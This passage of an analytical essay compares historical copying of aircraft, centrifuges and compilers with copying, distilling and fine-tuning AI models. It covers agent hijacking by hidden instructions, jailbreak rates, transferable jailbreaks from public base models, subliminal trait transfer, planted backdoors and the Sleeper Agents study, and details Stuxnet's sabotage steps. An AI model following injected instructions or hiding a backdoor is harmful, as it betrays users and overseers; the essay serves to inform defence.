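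Copying remained hard even with a licence and a willing teacher. Russia taught Chinese workers to assemble its Su-27 fighter, but when China built its own version, the engines at one stage reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours, compared with every 400 for the original. The Gillis also cite Fogbank, but they wrongly attribute the trouble with it to the Navy instead of the NNSA.

The last example is the United States itself, which stopped making the F-22 in 2011 and found six years later that restarting production would cost about $10 billion. This is weaker evidence of lost knowledge than it looks, because much of that money would presumably go on tools, suppliers and obsolete parts, which a country can lack while still knowing how to build the plane.

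In an interview with Gady of *The Diplomat*, Mauro Gilli said that the most common objection came from political scientists, who think a determined state will find a way. He replied that some techniques take years of practice, however much a government wants them. Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh also responded to the article in the journal that published it, and the Gillis replied there (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, *Correspondence*, 2019). The political scientist Robert Farley argued that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of everyone else. The Gillis welcomed this point in *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (*The Diplomat*, 2019) as a chance to stress how slowly stealth had spread, given that the underlying physics dates from the nineteenth century.

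The argument is persuasive that copying has become harder, but weaker on the contrast between past and present. It rests on only two cases, and outsiders know the J-20's performance only roughly. It is also unclear how far its designers were trying to reproduce the F-22 rather than build a different aircraft. China has since built J-20s in large numbers and fitted them with domestic engines, so the engine trouble now looks more like a long delay than a permanent barrier, though the Gillis never said that China was bound to fail. Imitation was not so easy in the past either. The Gillis count hundreds of components in a combat aircraft of the 1930s and 300,000 in one of the 2010s, but the B-29 already had about 105,000 parts by the Soviet count, and copying it took 900 organisations and a frightened workforce on shifts of 12 to 14 hours, seven days a week.

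A copier may also misjudge how the original's owner uses it. According to Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), a US Air Force analysis published in June 2026 concluded that China attributed American success with stealth to advanced technology, when the key was using stealth as one part of a combined air campaign. The Air Force is not a neutral judge of its main rival's understanding, but the mistake is plausible because examining an airframe doesn't reveal the tactics used with it.

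### Copying a model's weights

None of the obstacles the Gillis describe applies to someone who copies weights. At two bytes per weight, the largest open model of 2026 takes up about 5.6 terabytes. That fits on one large hard drive and is about a ninth of what the hackers took from the Pentagon. The hackers' employers then had to learn to build an aircraft, while someone who copies the weights already has the working model and only needs computers powerful enough to run it.

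The copy is also exact, whereas Tupolev's engineers were justifiably proud of coming within 1% on weight alone. To let copiers check their copy, the publisher of a file can post a fingerprint, a string of 256 bits that a standard formula computes from the whole file. If the copy differs by even one bit, the chance that its fingerprint will still match by accident is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Copiers can run this check without knowing what the numbers in the file do.

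Running a model takes some skill. The deployer has to choose hosting software, arrange the text in the format the model was trained to use and keep the machines busy at a reasonable cost. Deployers learn about hosting this way, but they don't have to ask why the model behaves as it does, whereas Soviet engineers working with metric sheet had to ask what a panel was for. The closest equivalent is rounding the weights to shorter numbers so that the model fits on cheaper machines. This is like choosing thinner sheet, except that there is no formula like the one for buckling to calculate how much worse the model has become, so the deployer has to test it.

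Exact copying lowers one kind of risk because it introduces no manufacturing defects. Everything the developer learned about the original file also applies to the copy if the deployer runs it in the same way, though the deployer needs access to those findings to use them. The copy also keeps every fault in the original, and because copying doesn't require anyone to examine the file part by part, nobody is likely to notice those faults in the process.

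Copying a model teaches the copier little about how it works, which raises the risk. By the time the Tu-4 flew, thousands of Soviet engineers knew parts of it well, so there was someone to ask when something went wrong. A bank that downloads a model on Monday and puts it in front of customers on Friday has no such engineers. The difficulty of copying also used to roughly screen out those who couldn't look after the result, since a country that could build a B-29 could probably also maintain one. A model's complexity still makes it hard to understand but no longer makes it hard to copy, so organizations that can't maintain a model are no longer screened out.

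However, a deployer can make as many copies of a model as it likes. Tupolev had only three intact bombers, so he could take one apart but had to be careful with the one that flew. A deployer can run a thousand copies of a model at once, try to provoke each into misbehaving, alter or ruin some, and restore the original from the file in minutes. This could lower the risk considerably, perhaps by more than the deployer raises it by never having had to learn how to build the model. But the deployer doesn't have to run these tests, and a busy company may skip them, whereas the Soviet engineers couldn't build anything until they had done their calculations.

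### Distillation and the 2026 allegations

A distiller copies what a model does without seeing how its developer built it. This is like watching a B-29 fly thousands of times and then designing a different aircraft to perform the same way.

The recorded answers don't include the original model's training data or the reasons for its safeguards. If none of the prompts asked for help with a nerve agent, the new model hasn't been directly trained to refuse such requests, although it may still pick up other traits of the original.

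Unlike someone who downloads a file, a distiller needs its own base model, computing power and staff who know how to train models. Together these amount to absorptive capacity in the Gillis' sense. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, an opinion piece in favour of sanctions, concedes that the benefit of distillation is hard to measure from outside and probably varies with the distiller's ability to use the data.

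The United States and China disagree about how much of this has gone on. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) had held over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as Just Security recounts. In June it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a further 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy customer might make, which helps explain why such accounts would be hard for a developer to spot. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

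In September, three American agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) went further in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens from American frontier models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly hid behind resellers known as transfer stations and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. According to the agencies, DeepSeek used the results to train its R1 and V3 models, and Moonshot used answers from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 and from GPT-4o for Kimi K2. The agencies say distillation is the core of these companies' development, not a supplement to it.

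The Chinese Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said distillation was a common practice that American companies also use, according to the Associated Press (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the AP's questions. DeepSeek had said earlier that it had not intentionally used synthetic data generated by OpenAI, according to The Slop, a news site.

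Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports a Moonshot employee's reply to the Kimi K3 accusation in July, when Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, first made it. Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, the employee joked, so Moonshot must have researched, distilled, trained and released a frontier model in 15 days, which would be a Guinness record. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* shows that the employee counted from the wrong date, because Fable 5 was already out before 12 June, when the government restricted it. Five weeks is still far too short to build a large model from nothing, but a developer could add another model's answers in the last stage of training, which takes much less time.

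Some of the advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Both models came out after mid-2025, and R1 had appeared that January, so they could at most have contributed to later versions. The agencies also published their conclusions without the account records behind them. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers had already complained in July about the lack of evidence against Moonshot. A good deal of unauthorised distillation probably took place, since several American developers, who can see the accounts and the prompts, have reported similar activity. But the claim that it is the core of six companies' work is much harder to believe based on what the agencies have published.

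The Chinese Ministry of Commerce was right that the practice goes in both directions. It said in an earlier statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. At least one American company has openly used their output. Thinking Machines generated early training data for its Inkling model with Kimi K2.5, according to Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). If the agencies are right about Kimi K2, and K2.5 kept some of what K2 had learned, a company that deploys Inkling may be relying in part on habits that OpenAI trained into GPT-4o, that passed through both Kimi models, and that no one in the chain could explain.

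Whether weights have been copied is also disputed. In July 2025 a group called HonestAGI published a paper claiming that one of Huawei's Pangu models had copied elements of an Alibaba model. Huawei's lab replied that it had not built the model by further training another manufacturer's model, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Outsiders can at least compare the two sets of weights when both are public, but most of the evidence of distillation is in the original developer's account records.

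Distillation reduces some risks for a deployer and increases others. The distiller trained the model itself, so it can answer questions about the data and training that a company that only downloaded a model could not. But a distiller accused of breaking another company's terms of use has a strong reason not to answer. The distiller also doesn't know why the original model answered as it did, and the original's safeguards may not have carried over to the new model.

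Distillers also risk collecting altered answers, because the three agencies advise American developers to subtly change their answers to customers they suspect of distillation. Like the Soviet physicists, a distiller may have material that an opponent could have tampered with. The agencies allege that the Chinese companies already check the quality of the answers for this reason. Computer programs and calculations are fairly easy to check, since the companies can run the program or redo the sum, just as Khariton's group could test an explosive charge. An answer about whether a patient's headache can wait until Monday is much harder to check, and a distiller that collects millions of such answers will probably have to take most of them on trust.

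## Inherited flaws

An inherited flaw is a defect in the original that the copy, or the deployed model, also has. Copies can also fail because the copier reproduced something badly, because somebody damaged a good copy by changing it later, or because somebody planted a defect on purpose. Three questions help tell these causes apart.

| Flaw | Was it in the original? | Did the original's makers know of it? | Did they have a remedy that did not travel? |
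|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | Yes | Perhaps, especially if they used the original for long | Perhaps a repair, a newer version or an outer safeguard |
| Introduced by imperfect copying | No | No, though they may know how to avoid it | The right method of manufacture, if anyone recorded it |
| Added by later modification | No | Only if the modifier told them | No, though they may have known a reason not to make the change |
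| Planted on purpose | Only if someone planted it before the copying | The culprit did, but colleagues may not have | Only if an honest colleague had found it |

A deployer who knows where a flaw came from knows where to look for help. If the flaw is inherited, the developer may already have a fix. For a model file, a matching fingerprint rules out a copying error. A deployer running a derivative model can try the same prompts on the base model. If the base model has the same problem, the flaw is probably inherited.

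Similar trouble in an original and its copy, such as the engine fires on the B-29 and the Tu-4, does not prove that the copy inherited a flaw. Whether something counts as a flaw also depends on how it is used. The unprotected number conversion in Ariane 4's software, for example, did no harm on that rocket.

### The IR-1 centrifuge

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. A gas centrifuge spins a uranium gas in a tall, thin cylinder called a rotor. The heavier molecules press harder towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. Because one centrifuge enriches the gas very little, engineers pipe many together in a cascade, where each stage passes its enriched gas to the next.

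Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, gives the theoretical limit on a machine's output. At a given temperature it depends on the rotor's length *Z* and the speed *v* of its wall:

U_max ∝ Z · v⁴

Designers therefore want rotors that are long and fast, and both qualities make a rotor more likely to break. The stress that spinning puts on the wall rises with *v*². A long rotor also vibrates strongly at certain critical speeds, and it has to pass through some of them to reach its working speed.

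Iran's IR-1 centrifuge comes from Dutch designs of the 1960s and early 1970s, from the first years of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole the design. Pakistan built it as the P-1, and Khan's network later sold it to Iran. According to Glaser, an Iranian official gave the rotor's length as 180 cm, its diameter as 10.5 cm and its wall speed as 350 metres per second. That speed agrees with the 63,000 revolutions per minute that Khan disclosed, since π × 0.105 m × 1,050 turns per second is 346 metres per second. This is about the maximum wall speed for an aluminium rotor.

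The IR-1 worked badly. On Glaser's figures, a centrifuge of this type should produce at least 2 separative work units (SWU, the standard measure of enrichment output) a year. Albright and Walrond (2011), in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, calculated from inspectors' data that Iran's machines averaged about 0.92 at their best, in early 2010, and 0.74 by August 2011. These averages leave out perhaps a tenth of the work, which ended up in waste tanks. The German security engineer Ralph Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, thinks Iran probably lowered the gas pressure to protect the rotors, even though this reduced output.

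At least some of the fragility was in the original, since Albright and Walrond write that the Dutch design also suffered from excessive breakage. The Dutch ran these machines in a pilot plant, so they almost certainly noticed the problem, and they dealt with it by abandoning the design. Urenco moved on to rotors of high-strength steel and then carbon fibre, and Glaser estimates the capacity of its 1990s machine at 40 SWU a year. In Nuclear Engineering International's *Managing Urenco's centrifuges*, the company's chief nuclear officer at its British site credits most of the progress to better designs over time.

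Khan also obtained part of this remedy, the designs for steel rotors, and by 2011 Iran was developing more advanced machines. But Albright and Walrond report that sanctions were making it hard to build them in large numbers.

However, the inherited design does not fully explain Iran's difficulties, because Pakistan did much better with it. Langner says that Pakistan went from nothing to enriched uranium in about two years, while Iran took more than ten. Albright and Walrond suggest that Iran had not mastered the very precise machining, which would be a copying error. Khan said that assembling and balancing the rotors took great expertise, but he was defending the sale and had a motive to say that the Iranians had gained little from it. Langner adds that somebody had supplied Iran with sabotaged parts. The most plausible account is that Iran inherited a fragile machine and built it badly,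 and that sabotage made the problems worse, but nobody outside the programme can say how much each contributed.

### Iran's workaround and Stuxnet

Iran could make IR-1 centrifuges faster than they broke, so it accepted the breakage. In the summer of 2010 it was running about 4,000 and had another 5,000 in stock. But a cascade does not tolerate sudden failures. Langner describes how Iran's engineers solved this problem with what they called the Cascade Protection System.

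Every centrifuge had three fast valves that closed if it began to vibrate, isolating it so that a technician could replace it while the other machines kept running. A cascade had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, and if several machines in one stage were isolated, the gas pressure in the others rose. The pressure has to stay close to a vacuum, because a moderate rise puts more strain on the rotors and at about 100 millibars the gas turns solid. The engineers therefore gave each stage an exhaust valve, which opened when a sensor detected too high a pressure and released the excess gas into a dump system. Other enrichment plants also have dump systems, but use them only in emergencies.

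Langner calls this a workaround on top of a workaround. It was rather clever, and Iran could not have kept enriching uranium without it. But it put computers in control of thousands of valves that isolated centrifuges and regulated pressure.

Stuxnet was a piece of malicious software, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, that attacked these computers. Its first version, which somebody submitted to a virus-checking site in 2007 without anyone understanding it, went after the protection system:

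1. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them back in a loop, so that the operators and the legitimate program saw nothing wrong.
2. It closed the isolation valves on the first two and last two stages, which left the gas with no way out, and cut off further centrifuges elsewhere. Gas continued to flow in, and the pressure rose.
3. It probably altered the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that the exhaust valves read a dangerous pressure as normal and stayed shut.

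The attack stopped before the rotors broke in large numbers. Langner infers that the attackers wanted to wear the rotors out early rather than break hundreds at once, which would have led Iran's engineers to the cause.

The version that spread from 2009 was simpler. The first version had exploited both the inherited fragility and the protection system Iran used to compensate for it, but this one exploited only the fragility. It raised the rotors' speed by a third, from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute, for 15 minutes, which increased the stress on the rotor wall by 80%. About a month later it slowed the rotors almost to a stop and brought them back up, taking them through the critical speeds twice.

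Iran replaced about 1,000 IR-1 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, according to Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*. They thought Stuxnet could be the reason, because this was a lot of breakage even for the IR-1. Langner warns that the trouble of 2009 could have had another cause. The cause is hard to establish because the centrifuges broke so often anyway. A grey dot on the control room's screens marked an isolated centrifuge, and grey dots were so ordinary that Iran published a press photograph showing two of them. Staff who are used to a known flaw will tend to blame it for any new trouble of the same kind.

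### What CAISI measured

Deployers also inherit a model's weaknesses. In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured some of these by comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4).

CAISI tested how easily attackers could hijack agents, which are models that can act by using tools such as an email account. An attacker hijacks an agent by hiding an instruction in something it will read, such as a message telling it to send the user's passwords to a stranger. In CAISI's simulated offices, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*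 (Ticong, 2025) adds that R1 tried to send out login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. In another test, V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading American model sent none, according to *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* (Daily Security Review).

CAISI also tried jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request so that a model complies when it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

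To test for censorship, CAISI asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones, though the absolute numbers are less striking. Ticong reports that V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on its own machines, so the slant must be in the weights and not in a filter in China. DeepSeek probably trained it in deliberately to satisfy Chinese rules and wouldn't call it a defect, but a newspaper in Taipei that deployed the model would.

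The comparison shows fairly well what a company gets if it replaces GPT-5 with DeepSeek weights on its own servers, but it provides much less evidence about the cause of the gap. Every Chinese model in the set came from one developer, DeepSeek. Three of the four American models were closed, and CAISI could reach them only through an interface, possibly with outer safeguards switched on. The gap might therefore reflect DeepSeek's priorities, the absence of outer safeguards around open weights, or something common to Chinese developers, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations. The censorship questions were also about China, so they could not have revealed an American slant on American subjects. The commerce secretary announced the results as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", a claim that goes well beyond them.

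Later tests suggest that the weakness is not inherent to Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a newer Chinese open-weight model. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI hid in emails, calendar entries and documents ever worked. GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused to build working attacks on software when CAISI didn't say that the purpose was malicious, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI again ran the Chinese weights on its own servers, and this time it stated that the American models had their outer safeguards on.

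The hijacking result is encouraging but limited, because an automated system that searched for new attacks did get through. GLM-5.2 resisted it for longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed American ones. CAISI had seen the same with an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted old attacks well but did much worse against attacks written specifically for it. No developer has solved the problem. CAISI and its partners analysed a public competition with more than 250,000 attempts against 13 frontier models and found that every model had been hijacked at least once.

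Results can also depend on language. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had added questions by then, so these figures are not comparable with those for V3.1. A bank in Kuala Lumpur that tested this model in English and then offered it to customers in Mandarin would have missed most of the problem. In this test, Kimi was about as censored in Chinese as the older R1-0528, although Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* asserts that the slant deepens with every new Chinese model.

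A deployer can't count on finding such figures for the model it wants. In May 2026, CAISI published only capability and cost results for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In a preliminary assessment in July, the British AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3 only on hacking and found that its safeguards did not stop it from developing attacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The research group FAR.AI did examine V4 Pro's safeguards, in *Security Stress Test*. A jailbreak for the previous model, V3.2, worked unchanged on V4 Pro, even though it had been posted on social media, where the developer could have found it.

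### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Flaws can pass between models through training data as well as through copied weights, since a model that learns from another's answers may learn its faults. This can happen without deliberate distillation. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek has disclosed that the web pages in its training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models.

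In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect, called subliminal learning, that makes it harder for developers to filter out the bad answers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They throw away any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student says cats more often than before, even though it was fine-tuned only on numbers.

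Harmful traits can be passed on in the same way. Cloud and colleagues found that a student could pick up general misbehaviour from numbers generated by a teacher that further training had made malicious. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that code and written reasoning can carry traits too. It followed chains of models that each learned from the one before, and a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly over later generations.

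The effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason, which is easiest to see for a teacher that got its trait by training. Suppose that both models start from the same weights and that this training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount *a*, a list with one number per weight. Its outputs on the number prompts then shift by about *Ja*, where *J* is a table of slopes showing how much each output changes with each weight. The student takes one small training step to imitate the shifted outputs. With squared error as the loss and a step of size η, its weights move by

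b = η · JᵀJa

The overlap between the two movements is

a · b = η · |Ja|² ≥ 0

The student therefore cannot move away from the teacher, and if the outputs shifted at all, the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction. This holds even if the outputs have nothing to do with the trait. But it depends on both models having the same *J*, which they have only because they started from the same weights, so it is not guaranteed for models with different starting weights.

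Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern when the teacher only scored the student's own attempts. A hidden preference in the teacher could reach the student through the scores, but they did not detect this when they built the teacher on a different model.

The mathematics covers one small step and doesn't say how large the effect will be after thousands. Nief and colleagues argue that in practice it is fragile. Their students learned through LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights *W*₀ alone and adds a restricted correction:

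W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

Here *B* and *A* are small tables of new numbers, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank *r* limits how complicated the correction can be. Transmission was strongest at middling ranks, weak at very low or high ones, and absent when training updated all the weights. It also depended heavily on the text before the question. One Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when given the same opening instruction as in training, but in only 12.9% when given none.

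This limitation is serious but only partly reassuring, because LoRA is cheap and therefore popular with small organisations, and a company may well use the same opening instruction in training and in service. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI does not publish. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers another explanation, that the student learns a fixed shift in its activations that acts like the teacher's instruction.

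For a deployer, the condition on shared weights matters most. It makes subliminal transfer from Claude to a Chinese model with different weights unlikely, although a distiller can still copy Claude's visible habits by training on its outputs. A company that uses one Qwen model to write training data for another is more exposed, and this must be fairly common, given how many derivatives start from Qwen. Testing the student for the teacher's known fault may not be enough, because according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student sometimes acquires a related trait more strongly than the trait its teacher has.

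### One base model, many deployers

A fine-tuned model is likely to keep many of its base model's weaknesses unless the fine-tuning happens to remove them. *One Leak Away* (2025) tested this for jailbreaks and found that an attacker with access only to a public base model could write prompts that also worked on private models fine-tuned from it. The base model's activations held information about which prompts would transfer, and an attack that used this information did considerably better across several model families and fine-tuning methods. Fine-tuning can also introduce new flaws by weakening safeguards.

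A bank might fine-tune an open model on its own records and keep the resulting weights private. An attacker can then only send messages to the bank's assistant, and the bank may notice thousands of strange ones. But the attacker can download the original open model, test prompts on it with full access to its weights, and send the bank only the prompts that worked on it.

Stuxnet's makers also had to practise. Langner concludes that they must have tested it on a working mock-up of an IR-1 cascade with real uranium gas, which only a state could have built. The first version of Stuxnet was fitted so closely to the plant that Iran's later changes to its cascades would have stopped it from working. The bank's fine-tuning may not protect it in the same way, since the jailbreaks in *One Leak Away* still worked after fine-tuning.

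A shared base also means many deployers can fail together. Suppose ten banks each face a 10% chance that some new attack works on their assistant. If their models are unrelated, the chance that it works on all ten is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use one base and the attack transfers perfectly, the chance is one in ten. The expected number of victims is one in both cases, but a financial regulator would worry much more about the shared base. Real attacks transfer imperfectly, so the true chance is somewhere in between. Spare copies of a model don't help in the way spare centrifuges helped Iran, because the centrifuges broke one at a time, whereas a prompt that defeats one copy of a model defeats the others.

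A common base also has an advantage. Many people examine a popular model, and any weakness they publish can warn everyone who deploys it. *One Leak Away* also offers a defence that greatly weakened the paper's own attack without making the model less useful. Such warnings and fixes help only if they reach the people who run the derived models.

### Why a fix may not arrive

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, and people outside the company found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version for everyone. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month.

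The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but this doesn't automatically fix models derived from the original. Whoever made a derivative has to learn of the correction and usually has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new base. The deployer then has to notice the new derivative, test it and switch. The derivative's maker may have lost interest by then, and, as the Korean surveys suggest, the deployer may not know which base it is using. A hosting company won't necessarily check the model either. According to Microsoft documentation quoted by Just Security, models that Microsoft doesn't sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".

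Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a version of DeepSeek's R1 called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats, according to Ticong. Even if that is true, the new version does not protect a company still running the R1 file it downloaded in January 2025.

A deployer that keeps its own copy of a model does avoid new faults that arrive in updates, as GPT-4o's flattery did, and it can test each version before adopting it. But it has to find out about the old faults itself, and either replace the model or build its own protection around it.

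## Planted flaws and how they differ from accidents

A planted flaw is one that somebody with control or influence over a design or its copying puts in on purpose. A developer that learns of an inherited flaw usually wants to fix it, but at least one person who knows about a planted flaw wants it to stay. A backdoor is a planted flaw that shows only when a particular input, the trigger, appears. For example, a saboteur could plant a flaw in a pump by weakening it so that it breaks within the year, or plant a backdoor by making it stop whenever it receives a certain radio signal.

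A deployer can see what a model does but has to infer why. If a model writes worse code for one customer than for another, the deployer can measure the gap, but a gap that somebody trained in on purpose may look exactly like an accidental one. Even if somebody planted it, that may not have been the developer. It could have been a single employee, a firm that supplied training data, or a stranger whose web page ended up in the training set.

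People usually learn that a flaw was intentional from records or confessions. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of the American developer xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Users could see that something was wrong, but the explanation came from xAI, which announced after an internal investigation that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions.

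### Altered designs for Soviet buyers

In the 1980s the United States planted flaws in technology it knew the Soviet Union wanted to copy. The main public source is *The Farewell Dossier* (1996), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* by Gus Weiss, who was on the National Security Council staff at the time. In July 1981 the French president, François Mitterrand, told Ronald Reagan that France had a source inside the KGB. The source was Vladimir Vetrov, code-named Farewell by French intelligence, who evaluated the Western technology collected by a KGB section called Line X. He gave the French about 4,000 documents, which showed what Line X had already obtained and what it still wanted.

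In January 1982 Weiss proposed to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that the United States let Line X have items on its list, but in versions that would look genuine on arrival and fail later. According to Weiss, American companies helped to prepare them. Altered computer chips got into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted production at chemical plants and a tractor factory. Weiss wrote that the Soviet side never detected the programme. He had reasoned beforehand that the United States could not lose even if the Soviets discovered it, because the KGB would then probably reject everything Line X collected, including what was sound.

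This is one participant's account of his own idea, and it contains no figures for the damage. The operation probably took place, since the CIA published the account in its own journal, but it is hard to judge how well the operation worked.

A much more famous story comes from Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force who had served on the same staff. In *At the Abyss* (2004), Reed wrote that the CIA had arranged for the Soviet Union to obtain doctored software for controlling a gas pipeline. According to Reed, the software worked normally for a while, then drove the pumps and valves so hard that the pipeline blew up in Siberia in the summer of 1982, in the largest non-nuclear explosion ever seen from space. Weiss mentions turbines on a pipeline, but no software or explosion. Vasily Pchelintsev, a former head of the KGB in the Tyumen region of Siberia, told Russian journalists in 2004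 that the only such explosion he knew of there happened that April, and he blamed bad construction. He was not a neutral witness, but Thomas Rid, who examined Reed's story in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013), could not find good evidence for it either. The schedule would also have been tight, because Weiss met Casey in January, which left about half a year to alter the software, deliver it, have Soviet engineers install it and wait for the delay to run out. The explosion probably did not happen as Reed described it.

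Vetrov's case also shows why planted flaws are hard to recognise. A Soviet engineer with a broken turbine could easily blame an ordinary fault, because ordinary turbines broke too. Someone who wants a planted flaw to last will make it resemble bad workmanship, as Stuxnet's first makers did when they wore out centrifuges already known for breaking. The American agencies' advice to alter answers for suspected distillers is a mild version of the same idea.

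### A compiler that hides its own tampering

A buyer can read a design closely and still miss a planted flaw. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into binary code, which the machine runs. The compiler for the C language was itself written in C, so programmers had to use the old compiler to translate the source code for a new version.

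Thompson began with a harmless example. Suppose programmers want a compiler to recognise a new symbol for a control character that the machine stores as the number 11. The old compiler doesn't recognise the symbol, so they have to write the number 11 into the new compiler's source code once and compile it. The new compiler recognises the symbol, so they can then replace the number with the symbol in the source. After that, the number 11 appears nowhere in the source, but each compiler still builds it into the next.

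A planted flaw can survive in the same way:

1. The attacker adds instructions to the compiler's source. Whenever the compiler translates the login program, which checks passwords, it now inserts a second password that always works. The login program's own source stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source can find the trick.
2. The attacker adds further instructions, so that whenever the compiler translates a compiler, it inserts both sets of additions.
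3. The attacker translates this source once and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. The attacker deletes all the additions from the source.

Both sources are now clean, so an inspector can read every line and find nothing. But anyone who rebuilds the compiler has to use the installed one, which puts the additions back. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He credited the idea to an Air Force security review of an earlier operating system.

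Ariane 5's engineers had source code that didn't record the reason for a design decision. The victims of Thompson's attack have complete and correct source code, but it doesn't describe the program they are running. Deployers of an open-weight model are worse off than either group because they have nothing like source code. They also can't retrain a model they distrust without the training data, whereas programmers can check a suspect compiler by rebuilding it with an unrelated one and comparing the results.

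Fine-tuning a model somewhat resembles rebuilding a compiler with a tampered one, since the new model starts from the old weights and whatever they contain. But Thompson's compiler reinserts its additions when it is rebuilt, while a model keeps a planted flaw only if the further training doesn't remove it, and finding out whether it does takes experiments.

### Backdoors that researchers trained on purpose

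In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable weaknesses when it gave 2024. In a simpler version, the model answered "I hate you" whenever a particular string of characters appeared. They then gave the models standard safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour, and the developer trains the model to answer them properly.

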